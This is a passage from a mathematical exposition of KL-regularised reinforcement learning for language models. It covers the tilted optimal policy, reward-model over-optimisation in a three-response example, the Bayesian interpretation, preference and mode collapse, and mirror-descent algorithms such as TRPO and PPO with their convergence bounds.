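The term $\beta\ln Z$ is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and its regularised value is $\beta\ln Z$. The regularised value of any other policy is lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

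The identity also applies when the network cannot represent $\pi^*$. Within any set of policies, the one with the highest regularised objective has the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A policy that drops responses holding half of the probability under $\pi^*$, and keeps the others in proportion, scores only $\beta\ln 2$ below $\pi^*$, but one that often gives responses to which $\pi^*$ assigns almost no probability can score far lower.

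### Three responses, one of them misjudged

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model is right about the two common responses and badly wrong about the rare one, where an error is most likely if the training comparisons came from the reference policy.

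| Policy | Probabilities | KL from reference | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700, 0.290, 0.010 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.270 |
| $\beta=2$ | 0.572, 0.391, 0.037 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.318 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.414, 0.467, 0.119 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.229 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.102, 0.312, 0.587 | 2.21 | 2.07 | −0.862 |

At $\beta=2$, most of the shifted probability moves from the first response to the second, which raises true reward. But the tilt multiplies the second response's weight by $e^{1/\beta}$ and the third's by $e^{3/\beta}$, so as the penalty weakens, the third overtakes the others despite its low probability under the reference policy. True reward peaks near $\beta=1.9$. Below about $\beta=1.13$, the optimal policy has lower true reward than the reference policy, while learned reward keeps rising as $\beta$ falls.

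As $1/\beta$ increases, the true reward of $\pi^*$ changes at a rate equal to the covariance between $r$ and $\hat r$ under $\pi^*$, so the turning point is where this covariance is zero. In this example the covariance is 0.14 under the reference and −1.42 at $\beta=0.5$. A reward model can therefore agree well with the true reward on samples from the reference but poorly on samples from the policy that it produces. All the policies in the table are exact optima, so better optimisation would not help.

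### Several steps

In a problem with many steps, the same tilt applies in every state, with the soft Q-function in place of the learned reward. The soft Q-function $q^*(s,a)$ is the action value that solves the regularised Bellman equation with $\hat r$ as the reward, so it includes all later penalties. If $v^*(s)$ is the KL smooth maximum of $q^*(s,\cdot)$, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(q^*(s,a)-v^*(s))/\beta}.$$

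For a language model with $\gamma=1$ and a reward only at the last token, $q^*$ at each token before the last equals $v^*$ at the next token. Multiplying the token probabilities therefore cancels every value except the first and leaves the final reward in place. This recovers the tilted distribution over whole responses.

The shortfall identity carries over too. Applying the one-step identity in state $s$, with $q^*(s,\cdot)$ as the reward, shows that any policy $\pi$ satisfies

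$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,q^*(s,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)(s)=v^*(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)(s).$$

Subtracting the Bellman equation for $\pi$'s own regularised value $v^\pi$ leaves $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)(s)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected shortfall in the next state. Repeating this for every later state gives

$$v^*(s)-v^\pi(s)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

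In the stay-or-leave problem with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy stays with probability 0.981. Always staying has a KL divergence of $-\ln 0.981\approx0.019$ from the optimal policy at every step. The discounted sum of these divergences is 0.19, which is the difference between the optimal regularised value of 3.26 and the value of 3.07 for always staying.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, describes the right-hand side as $\beta$ times the KL divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories, which end with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the log ratio. One consequence is that if an estimate of $q^*$ has a small error $f(a)$ for each action, the resulting shortfall in that state is about $\mathrm{Var}(f)/2\beta$, so halving the errors cuts the shortfall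 to a quarter. Liu proves that, with known rewards and a simulator for the transitions, the number of samples needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ when $\varepsilon<\beta$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ without a penalty. This advantage disappears if the penalty is used only to approximate the unregularised optimum, because $\beta$ must then be smaller than $\varepsilon$.

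### The reference as a prior

The tilting formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior and $\hat r/\beta$ as the log-likelihood. In their model, a yes-or-no variable marks a response as "optimal" with probability $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$. This requires rewards of at most zero, but subtracting a constant from every reward ensures that and leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. $\pi^*$ is then the distribution of responses given that they are marked optimal. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, the prior odds of the third response against the first are 1 to 70, and the likelihood ratio of $e^3\approx20$ raises them to about 20 to 70.

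The overall probability of a yes is $Z$. Dividing the one-step identity by $\beta$ shows that the regularised objective divided by $\beta$ equals $\ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so it is at most $\ln Z$. In statistics, this quantity is called an evidence lower bound. Variational inference raises such a bound by adjusting a distribution that is easy to sample from until it approximates the posterior. Training a language model with a KL penalty is an instance of this method.

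Korbak and colleagues conclude from the equivalence that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that maximising reward is the wrong way to think about it. Without a penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, which would ruin a language model even if the reward were perfect. Training without a penalty does make text repetitive and less fluent, whereas some methods that fit a target distribution without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. But the equivalence is exact, so the choice between the two descriptions cannot change what an ideal optimiser would produce. The Bayesian description is still useful for distinguishing the choice of a wrong target from a bad approximation of the target. The loss of true reward in the three-response example comes entirely from choosing the wrong target.

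Although $\hat r/\beta$ acts as a log-likelihood in the formula, it is not evidence in the ordinary sense, because no one observed an event with probability $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. Bayes' rule also does not determine $\beta$, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing such settings. The formula does not include uncertainty about $\hat r$, so a reward fitted to ten comparisons and one fitted to a million produce equally confident posteriors if their values are the same.

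A practical benefit is that other methods of Bayesian inference can be used. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) samples from an approximation of $\pi^*$ without changing the model, which suits models available only through an API. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel, uses a small separate network to estimate how well each is likely to do, and from time to time replaces the least promising runs with copies of the best. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, it did better than prompting alone. With enough parallel runs, it also beat agents trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

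### Why exact conditioning takes too many risks

The Bayesian interpretation comes from an older framework, control as inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds a binary optimality variable to each step of an MDP, true with probability $e^{r}$, and asks which actions are likely given that every step was optimal. Working backwards from the last step gives the probability that every step from a given state onwards is optimal. The logarithms of these probabilities satisfy the soft Bellman equations if transitions are deterministic.

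When transitions are random, conditioning on success also changes beliefs about luck. In place of the expected next value, the equation has an exponential average, which for a general $\beta$ is

$$q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\beta\ln\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{v(s')/\beta}.$$

Take $\beta=1$, a uniform reference policy and a single choice between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.5. Under exact conditioning, the gamble has a value of $\ln(0.1\,e^5+0.9)=2.76$, and the resulting policy gambles 85% of the time. Conditioning on a good outcome in effect raises the gamble's probability of winning from 10% to 94%. The KL-regularised optimum uses the true expected reward and gambles 38% of the time.

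Levine approximates the posterior with a distribution that may change the policy but must keep the real transition probabilities. The best such approximation is the KL-regularised optimum, so in a random environment variational inference gives a more sensible policy than exact inference. The variational policy is also much easier to learn. Liu notes that learning the exact one can require a number of samples exponential in $1/\big(\beta(1-\gamma)\big)$, because rare lucky outcomes dominate the average and an agent has to see them to estimate it.

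The two versions agree for a language model writing a single response, because appending a token has only one possible result. They can differ when users or software tools reply. Hwang and colleagues define their target over whole trajectories, including the environment's responses, so when tools behave randomly, the target favours lucky runs as well as good decisions. Their trained network predicts average future reward, which probably reduces the bias towards lucky runs.

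*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) raises a difficulty beyond random transitions. It criticises the usual form of control as inference for agents that must learn how an unknown system behaves. It also reviews K-learning, an algorithm that O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, and reinterprets it as a modified form of control as inference that handles this uncertainty in a principled way.

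### A penalty or a budget

Instead of penalising divergence, a designer could set a limit $\kappa$ and maximise learned reward among policies with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\kappa$. Both approaches lead to the same family of policies. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimum for some $\beta$, and let $\kappa$ be its divergence from the reference. Any policy with a higher learned reward and no more divergence would beat $\pi^*$ on the regularised objective, so no such policy exists, and $\pi^*$ is also optimal under the limit $\kappa$. Dymetman shows that, for bounded rewards that are not all equal, limits and values of $\beta$ match one-to-one, up to the largest limit that has any effect. In the three-response example, a limit of 0.30 nats matches $\beta=1$, and limits above $-\ln 0.01\approx4.61$ have no effect, because the policy can already give the third response every time.

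The penalty strength $\beta$ is the rate at which the optimal learned reward rises with the divergence budget $\kappa$. At $\beta=1$, raising the budget by 0.01 nats adds about 0.01 to the learned reward. The gain per nat is largest near the reference. For a small budget, the total gain is roughly $\sqrt{2\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)}$, with the variance taken under the reference. At $\kappa=0.05$ this predicts a gain of 0.17, close to the actual 0.18. Korbak and colleagues mention an experiment in which reward rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout RLHF training, a regularity they say their account does not yet explain. The tilting formula gives the same pattern among exact optima close to the reference, but not over a whole training run.

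Fixing $\beta$ and fixing a divergence budget have different effects when the learned rewards are rescaled. Doubling every learned reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so at $\beta=1$ it would lower the true reward in the example from 0.229 to −0.862. A budget of 0.30 nats gives the same policy on either scale. Dymetman makes a related point about rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For the optimal policy to be correct 90% of the time, $\beta$ must be 0.23 if the reference is correct 10% of the time and 0.455 if it is correct half the time. He suggests choosing the target accuracy and working out $\beta$ from it. None of this determines how much divergence is safe. The best budget in the three-response example is about 0.05 nats, which can't be worked out from the learned rewards.

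### Responses that the reference never gives

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=0$, then $\pi^*(y)=0$ for every finite reward and every positive $\beta$, because any policy that gives $y$ positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the reference. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* therefore considers only policies that give positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference.

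This protects against some reward errors completely. If the reference in the three-response example never gave the third response, and the first two kept their relative probabilities, lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 would raise true reward to 0.754 instead of cutting it to −0.862. The same property also excludes any excellent response that the reference never gives.

Language models give almost every string a positive probability, so the practical limits come from very small probabilities. The optimal policy may give high probability to a response that is rare under the reference policy, but training still has to find that response. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. For rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, they prove that the number of samples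 needed by algorithms that access the model by sampling is, in the worst case, on the order of the smaller of this ratio and $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ is about 22,000.

### Preference collapse

Even with an accurate reward model, the optimal policy may represent people's preferences poorly. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer one answer to a question of taste and 40% prefer another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rewards differ by $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ reproduces the 60/40 split. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds rise from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}\approx58$, and the minority's answer appears less than 2% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this sharpening and points out that $\beta$ alone controls both how concentrated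 the policy is and how much weight the reference gets.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the reference policy's influence on the optimum. If the reference gives the answer a minority of people prefer 90% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ still gives it 86% of the time. They call it "preference collapse" when the reference is so one-sided that human preferences hardly matter. Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the reference does not solve the problem, because the optimal policy still contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a factor.

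To see how often this might happen, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference usually gave one response in a pair nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as they note, a response's probability shrinks with every extra token, so a short response can be far more probable than a long one that expresses the same view. An opinion can also be worded in many ways, and how often it appears depends on the combined probability of all its wordings.

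Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight one, so that each response's probability is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. They prove that no other regulariser in a broad class gives this result, apart from those that differ only by terms that do not affect the optimum. Without the KL penalty, however, the policy became less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is per token, rose from about 7 to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B. They therefore kept the KL penalty for responses whose reference probability is below a threshold, and used the entropy bonus for the rest. Compared with standard RLHF, this reduced the divergence between the policy's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

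Those figures measure agreement with $\hat r$, which is harmful where $\hat r$ is wrong. In the three-response example, the policy with the pure entropy bonus gives the misjudged response 84% of the time and earns a true reward of −1.57. The version with a threshold earns 0.59, better than any policy in the table, if the threshold is between 0.01 and 0.29, but −1.57 again if it is below 0.01. The reference's influence suppresses both minority views and errors on unusual responses, so removing it is safe only where the reward model is reliable.

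Whether a policy should match a 60/40 split in preferences depends on what caused the split. The labellers may belong to two groups with settled tastes, or they may all have found the choice difficult, and the Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish these cases. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match the split only for prompts with no single correct answer.

### Binary rewards

A program that checks a proof or a final answer usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. Models trained on such rewards often become more accurate on a single attempt but less varied, and with many attempts they may solve fewer problems than the original model. This does not follow from the exact optimum. All correct answers have the same reward, so the tilt leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $\pi^*$ approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference with all incorrect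 answers removed. If the reference is correct with probability $m$, the filtered model's divergence from it is $-\ln m$, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct.

Dymetman's explanation is that real networks may be unable to represent the filtered model. The regularised objective then ranks only approximations to it, and at $\beta=0.01$ one extra percentage point of accuracy outweighs up to one extra nat of divergence. A policy can easily be accurate by repeating one correct answer. He demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens agree. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it generally cannot check whether the last token matches the first. At $\beta=0.2$, three of the nine correct sequences made up 97% of its output, and at $\beta=0.1$ a single sequence did.

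The example shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much of the loss in large models it explains, because large models are far less restricted. Dymetman also found collapse in a policy that could represent the filtered model, when gradient ascent started from the reference with a small $\beta$. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced the collapse, so the path that training takes may cause some of it.

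One group of remedies changes how training measures the distance to the target. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{filtered model})$ is infinite for any policy that ever makes a mistake, but the divergence in the opposite direction is finite and penalises a policy for neglecting correct answers. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses a family of divergences that runs between the two directions. On theorems in the proof language Lean, its method beat earlier ones on coverage, which measures how many different theorems are proved over repeated attempts. However, greater variety can make a policy less accurate. In Dymetman's example, the policy closest to the filtered model in the opposite direction is correct only 39% of the time, so a user who needs one correct answer would be better off with the collapsed policy.

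Reversing the direction of the KL penalty to the reference changes the optimal policy itself, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, warn against expecting this to produce variety. With a weak penalty or equal rewards, the optimum tends to be concentrated under either direction of the penalty. With the usual penalty, two correct answers that the reference gives in a ratio of 99 to 1 keep that ratio at every $\beta$. They propose MARA, a method that defines a target with several modes. Such a target is possible because, by the tilting formula, adding $-\beta\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the reward of each good response cancels the reference's preference among them.

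*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward and proposes scaling by inverse probability to counter it. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead narrows the penalty. The full KL divergence has separate parts for the change in accuracy, changes among correct answers and changes among incorrect answers. The proposed penalty covers only changes among correct answers, so it does not penalise the policy for becoming more accurate. If the checker accepts some wrong answers, though, moving towards them is also unpenalised unless they displace other accepted answers.

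An ordinary KL penalty can preserve variety when the reference is good enough. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety declined continuously without a penalty. With a penalty, the trained model kept some of the original model's variety but was less accurate in training. The penalty could also hold back a weak model. By the tilting formula, if the reference is correct 1% of the time, the optimum at $\beta=0.3$ is correct only 22% of the time.

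*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a KL penalty ($\beta=0.3$) with replay on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Replay keeps training the model on correct solutions it found earlier. On the PantryPlan task, where the original model already gave varied solutions, the model trained with the KL penalty scored 0.93 for diversity, against 0.56 with replay, and solved slightly more problems within eight attempts (82.5% against 79.7%). On the MathIR task, the KL penalty again gave more variety, but the model solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% under replay.

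## Algorithms that solve regularised problems

Reinforcement learning papers use "KL regularisation" for two penalties with different effects. One keeps the policy near a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ throughout training, and its strength $\beta$ determines which policy is optimal. The other keeps each new policy near the previous one, and its strength $\lambda$ determines only the path training takes to the optimum. Optimisation papers usually give a step size $\eta=1/\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$.

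### A fixed reference and a moving one

With a moving reference, update $k+1$ penalises departure from the policy that update $k$ produced:

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\,q_k(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\Big\},\qquad \pi_{k+1}(a)\propto\pi_k(a)\,e^{q_k(a)/\lambda}.$$

When a whole response counts as one action, $q_k$ is the learned reward $\hat r$ at every update. Starting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $k$ updates therefore give a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{k\hat r/\lambda}$, which is the exact optimum for a fixed penalty of strength $\lambda/k$. This strength falls to zero as $k$ grows, so training ends at the response with the highest learned reward, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The KL term has no effect on the final policy because it vanishes once the policy stops changing, as *Geometric Value Iteration* (Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara, 2021) points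 out.

In the earlier example with three responses, the reward model was badly wrong about the rarest one. The table shows the true reward during training with $\lambda=2$, with and without a fixed penalty of $\beta=2$.

| Updates | Moving reference only | Moving reference and fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.313 |
| 4 | −0.862 | 0.317 |
| Limit | −2 | 0.318 |

A moving reference delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it. When $\lambda$ is raised to 20, ten updates have the same effect as one at the original value. Stopping after the first update would have worked well, but the learned rewards do not indicate when to stop.

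### Regularised modified policy iteration

The simplest algorithms for a fixed regulariser alternate between improving the policy and re-estimating its value. Geist and colleagues analyse a general version, regularised modified policy iteration. From a current guess $v_k$, each iteration has three steps:

1. Look one step ahead from $v_k$ to get the action values $q_k(s,a)$.
2. In each state, choose the policy $\pi_{k+1}$ that maximises the expected action value minus $\beta\Omega$.
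3. Apply the evaluation operator $T_{\pi_{k+1},\Omega}$ to $v_k$ a total of $m$ times to get $v_{k+1}$.

With $m=1$, this is regularised value iteration, which applies the smooth Bellman operator once per iteration. As $m$ goes to infinity, it becomes regularised policy iteration, which evaluates each policy fully before improving it.

In the stay-or-leave problem with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference, the first three iterations of value iteration from 0 gave 0.62, 1.06 and 1.39, and the limit is 3.26. Policy iteration from the same start gives 1.81, 3.03 and 3.26. Value iteration needs about 50 iterations to get as close to the limit as policy iteration does in three. But each iteration of policy iteration takes more computation, because full evaluation means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. Intermediate values of $m$ trade the number of iterations against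 the computation in each. With $m=5$, the first iteration gives 1.59.

In practice, algorithms estimate values from samples and fit them with neural networks, so both the improvement and the evaluation contain errors. Geist and colleagues bound the effect of these errors on the final policy, and get the same bound as for ordinary modified policy iteration. The bound shows that adding a regulariser is safe, but gives no reason to expect it to help. They suggest, but do not test, two possible advantages that the bound does not capture: policies that spread their probability more widely may visit states more evenly, and the smoother improvement step may be easier to approximate.

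### Mirror descent

Geist and colleagues then replace the fixed regulariser with a penalty for leaving the previous policy. They measure the change with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent:

$$D_\Omega(p\,\|\,p')=\Omega(p)-\Omega(p')-\langle\nabla\Omega(p'),\,p-p'\rangle.$$

The divergence $D_\Omega$ is the KL divergence when $\Omega$ is negative entropy, and half the squared Euclidean distance when $\Omega$ is half the sum of squared probabilities. In step 2, $\lambda D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$ replaces $\beta\Omega(\pi)$. The resulting update has the same form as mirror descent, a standard method of convex optimisation, with $-q_k$ in place of the gradient. The evaluation in step 3 can subtract the same divergence or omit it, and Geist and colleagues prove the same guarantee for both versions.

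For KL divergence, the guarantee follows from the shortfall identity of the previous section. Applying that identity with $\pi_k$ as the reference and $\pi_{k+1}$ as the optimum shows that, in any state, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\sum_a\big[\pi(a)-\pi_{k+1}(a)\big]q_k(a)\;\le\;\lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{k+1})\big].$$

Take $\pi$ to be an optimal policy of the original, unregularised problem. If it would do much better than $\pi_{k+1}$ on the current action values, then the update must have brought the policy much closer to it. The policy can only come so much closer in total. Summed over all updates, the right-hand side is at most $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the starting policy, which is at most $\lambda\ln|A|$ for a uniform start. The regret is the total loss of ordinary value over $n$ updates, and with exact computations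 Geist and colleagues bound its average by

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\big(v_*-v^{\pi_k}\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma\,\|v_*-v_0\|_\infty+\lambda\ln|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\,n}.$$

The average loss falls in proportion to $1/n$, whereas the loss under ordinary value iteration falls geometrically. The bound applies to the best policy found so far but not necessarily to the last one, so Geist and colleagues advise using the best one.

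The stay-or-leave problem shows how loose the bound is. With $\lambda=1$, full evaluation of each policy, and a starting policy that stays with probability one half, three updates raise the ordinary value from 0.91 to 3.81, 9.81 and then 9.99999. The total loss after the starting policy is 6.4, while the bound is about 1,700. The value converges to the true optimum of 10, whereas the optimal policy under a fixed penalty of the same strength is worth only 8.37.

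### Soft Q-learning, soft actor-critic, TRPO, MPO and PPO

Geist and colleagues show that several well-known algorithms are approximate versions of these schemes.

| Algorithm | Reference | Penalty in the value estimate | Policy step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning | Uniform | Yes | Exact formula |
| Soft actor-critic | Uniform | Yes | Network fitted to the formula |
| Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) | Previous policy | No | Direct maximisation within a KL limit |
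| Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation (MPO) | Previous policy | No | Network fitted to the formula |

Soft Q-learning is value iteration with an entropy bonus. It trains a network to predict the reward plus the discounted smooth maximum of the next state's action values, computed with an older copy of the network. With continuous actions, such as the torques of a robot's joints, the smooth maximum is an integral that is hard to compute. Soft actor-critic instead trains a second network, the policy, to minimise its KL divergence from the softmax of the action values. By the shortfall identity, minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising the regularised objective. The paper that introduced soft actor-critic presents it as policy iteration, but Geist and colleagues consider it closer to value iteration because it updates the value estimate by only one step between policy updates.

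TRPO corresponds to mirror descent with full evaluation of each policy, except that it limits the KL divergence, whereas mirror descent penalises it. MPO is derived from expectation–maximisation, a statistical method, but its update is nearly the same. Earlier theory had guaranteed only that TRPO and MPO improve steadily under certain assumptions, and gave no rate of convergence.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, departs further from the scheme. Let $\rho=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_k(a\mid s)$ be the probability ratio of a sampled action, and let $A$ be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

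$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function limits $\rho$ to the range between $1-c$ and $1+c$, and $c$ is often 0.2. An action with a positive advantage therefore earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

Clipping removes the incentive to move further, but it does not penalise a policy that has already moved too far. Suppose that the old policy gives two actions equal probability and that their advantages are 1 and −1. The clipped objective rises until the better action has probability 0.6 and then stays flat. Probabilities of 0.6 and 1 therefore score equally well, although their KL divergences from the old policy are 0.02 and 0.69. A KL penalty would give a single optimum. In PPO, the size of the change also depends on optimiser settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch. The mirror-descent guarantee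 relies on the exact form of the KL update, so it does not apply to PPO.

Because PPO clips relative to a recent policy, it limits the speed of training but does not change the final optimum. Developers who use PPO for RLHF therefore usually add a separate penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy.

### Averaging out errors in value estimates

If a moving reference slows down exact computations and does not change the solution, its value must lie in how it handles errors. Repeating the KL update gives

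$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_{j=0}^{k}q_j(s,a)\Big).$$

The policy depends on the sum of all past value estimates, or equivalently on their average multiplied by $(k+1)/\lambda$. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) uses this to explain why KL penalties help in practice. An ordinary greedy policy depends only on the latest estimate, so it has all of that estimate's error.

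Suppose one action is better than another by 1, and each estimate of the difference has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2. A policy that follows the latest estimate picks the worse action 31% of the time. The average of 25 estimates has a standard deviation of 0.4 and favours the worse action only 0.6% of the time.

Vieillard and colleagues turned this into a performance bound that depends on the average of the errors, so errors of opposite sign cancel. The bound also grows in proportion to the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas standard bounds grow with its square. They were the first to combine these two improvements. The mirror-descent bound of Geist and colleagues has neither improvement. It averages the sizes of the errors, so errors that alternate between +1 and −1 count as 1 at every step. If each evaluation is off by at most $\varepsilon$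 and the policy step is exact, that bound allows a long-run average loss of $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, or $180\,\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$. Geist and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the summed errors would be much better, and note that an older algorithm, dynamic policy programming, already had such a bound.

Vieillard and colleagues say that some of the assumptions behind the averaging result fail for neural networks, so they added extensive experiments. A network fitted to each new policy stores the sum of past estimates only approximately. But theory for finite problems supports these penalties. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) shows that value iteration with KL and entropy penalties can succeed with close to the smallest possible number of samples.

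If $\lambda$ changes during training, the average weights each estimate in proportion to the value of $1/\lambda$ at the time. A stronger penalty when estimates are noisy therefore reduces the influence of those estimates. Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the penalty to the errors in this way.

When a fixed penalty is used as well as a moving one, the influence of old estimates fades. After each update, $\beta\ln(\pi_{k+1}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals, up to a constant in each state, a moving average of the estimates that gives the newest one a weight of $\beta/(\beta+\lambda)$ and multiplies all the older weights by $\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the standard deviation of independent noise in the average settles at about 23% of that in a single estimate, whereas under a moving reference alone it would keep falling towards zero.

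Averaging can cancel only errors that vary from one estimate to the next. An error in $\hat r$ is the same at every update, so averaging does not reduce it. In the three-response example, each estimate overrates the third response by five points, so the error in the sum of its estimates grows by five points with every update.

### Convergence with both penalties

Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an update that includes both penalties:

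$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_a\pi(a)\,q_k(a)-\beta\,\Omega(\pi)-\lambda\,D_\Omega(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\Big\}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the regularised action value of $\pi_k$. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives regularised policy iteration. If the evaluation and the maximisation are exact, each update raises the regularised value in every state or leaves it unchanged. The bound on the distance to the regularised optimum shrinks at every update by a factor of

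$$1-(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}.$$

This is linear convergence, meaning that the number of correct digits grows linearly with the number of updates. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, the factor is 0.9 for $\lambda=0$, 0.95 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.99 for $\lambda=9$. Reducing the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 44, 90 and 458 updates respectively. The rate does not depend on the number of states or actions.

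*Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the method and proved a faster rate, with a factor of $\gamma$, under narrower conditions. With a constant step size, that rate requires $\lambda$ to be at most $\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma)$ and the regulariser to be strongly convex relative to the KL divergence, which excludes Tsallis entropy. For other convex regularisers at a constant step size, the paper proved only that the number of updates needed to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon$. Zhan and colleagues allow any positive step size and any convex regulariser.

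When each evaluation is off by at most some fixed amount, the policy converges at the same rate until it reaches an error floor. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\lambda=0$ and an evaluation error of 0.01, the general bound on the floor is 1.8. If the regulariser is strongly convex, as KL divergence is, and $\beta=1$, the bound is 0.19. The bound is lower because a strongly convex penalty stops small errors in the action values from changing the policy much. Averaging doesn't contribute to the improvement, since this lower floor is the same for every $\lambda$ and a larger $\lambda$ would average more estimates together. Zhan and colleagues assume only a limit on the size of each error, so the errors could all point in the same direction, and averaging might not reduce them.

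The fixed penalty also allows linear convergence with a constant step size. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* proves that, without this penalty, a constant $\lambda$ gives an average loss that falls like $1/n$. Linear convergence returns if each update multiplies $\lambda$ by at most $\gamma$, which steadily increases the step size.

### Learning from sampled transitions

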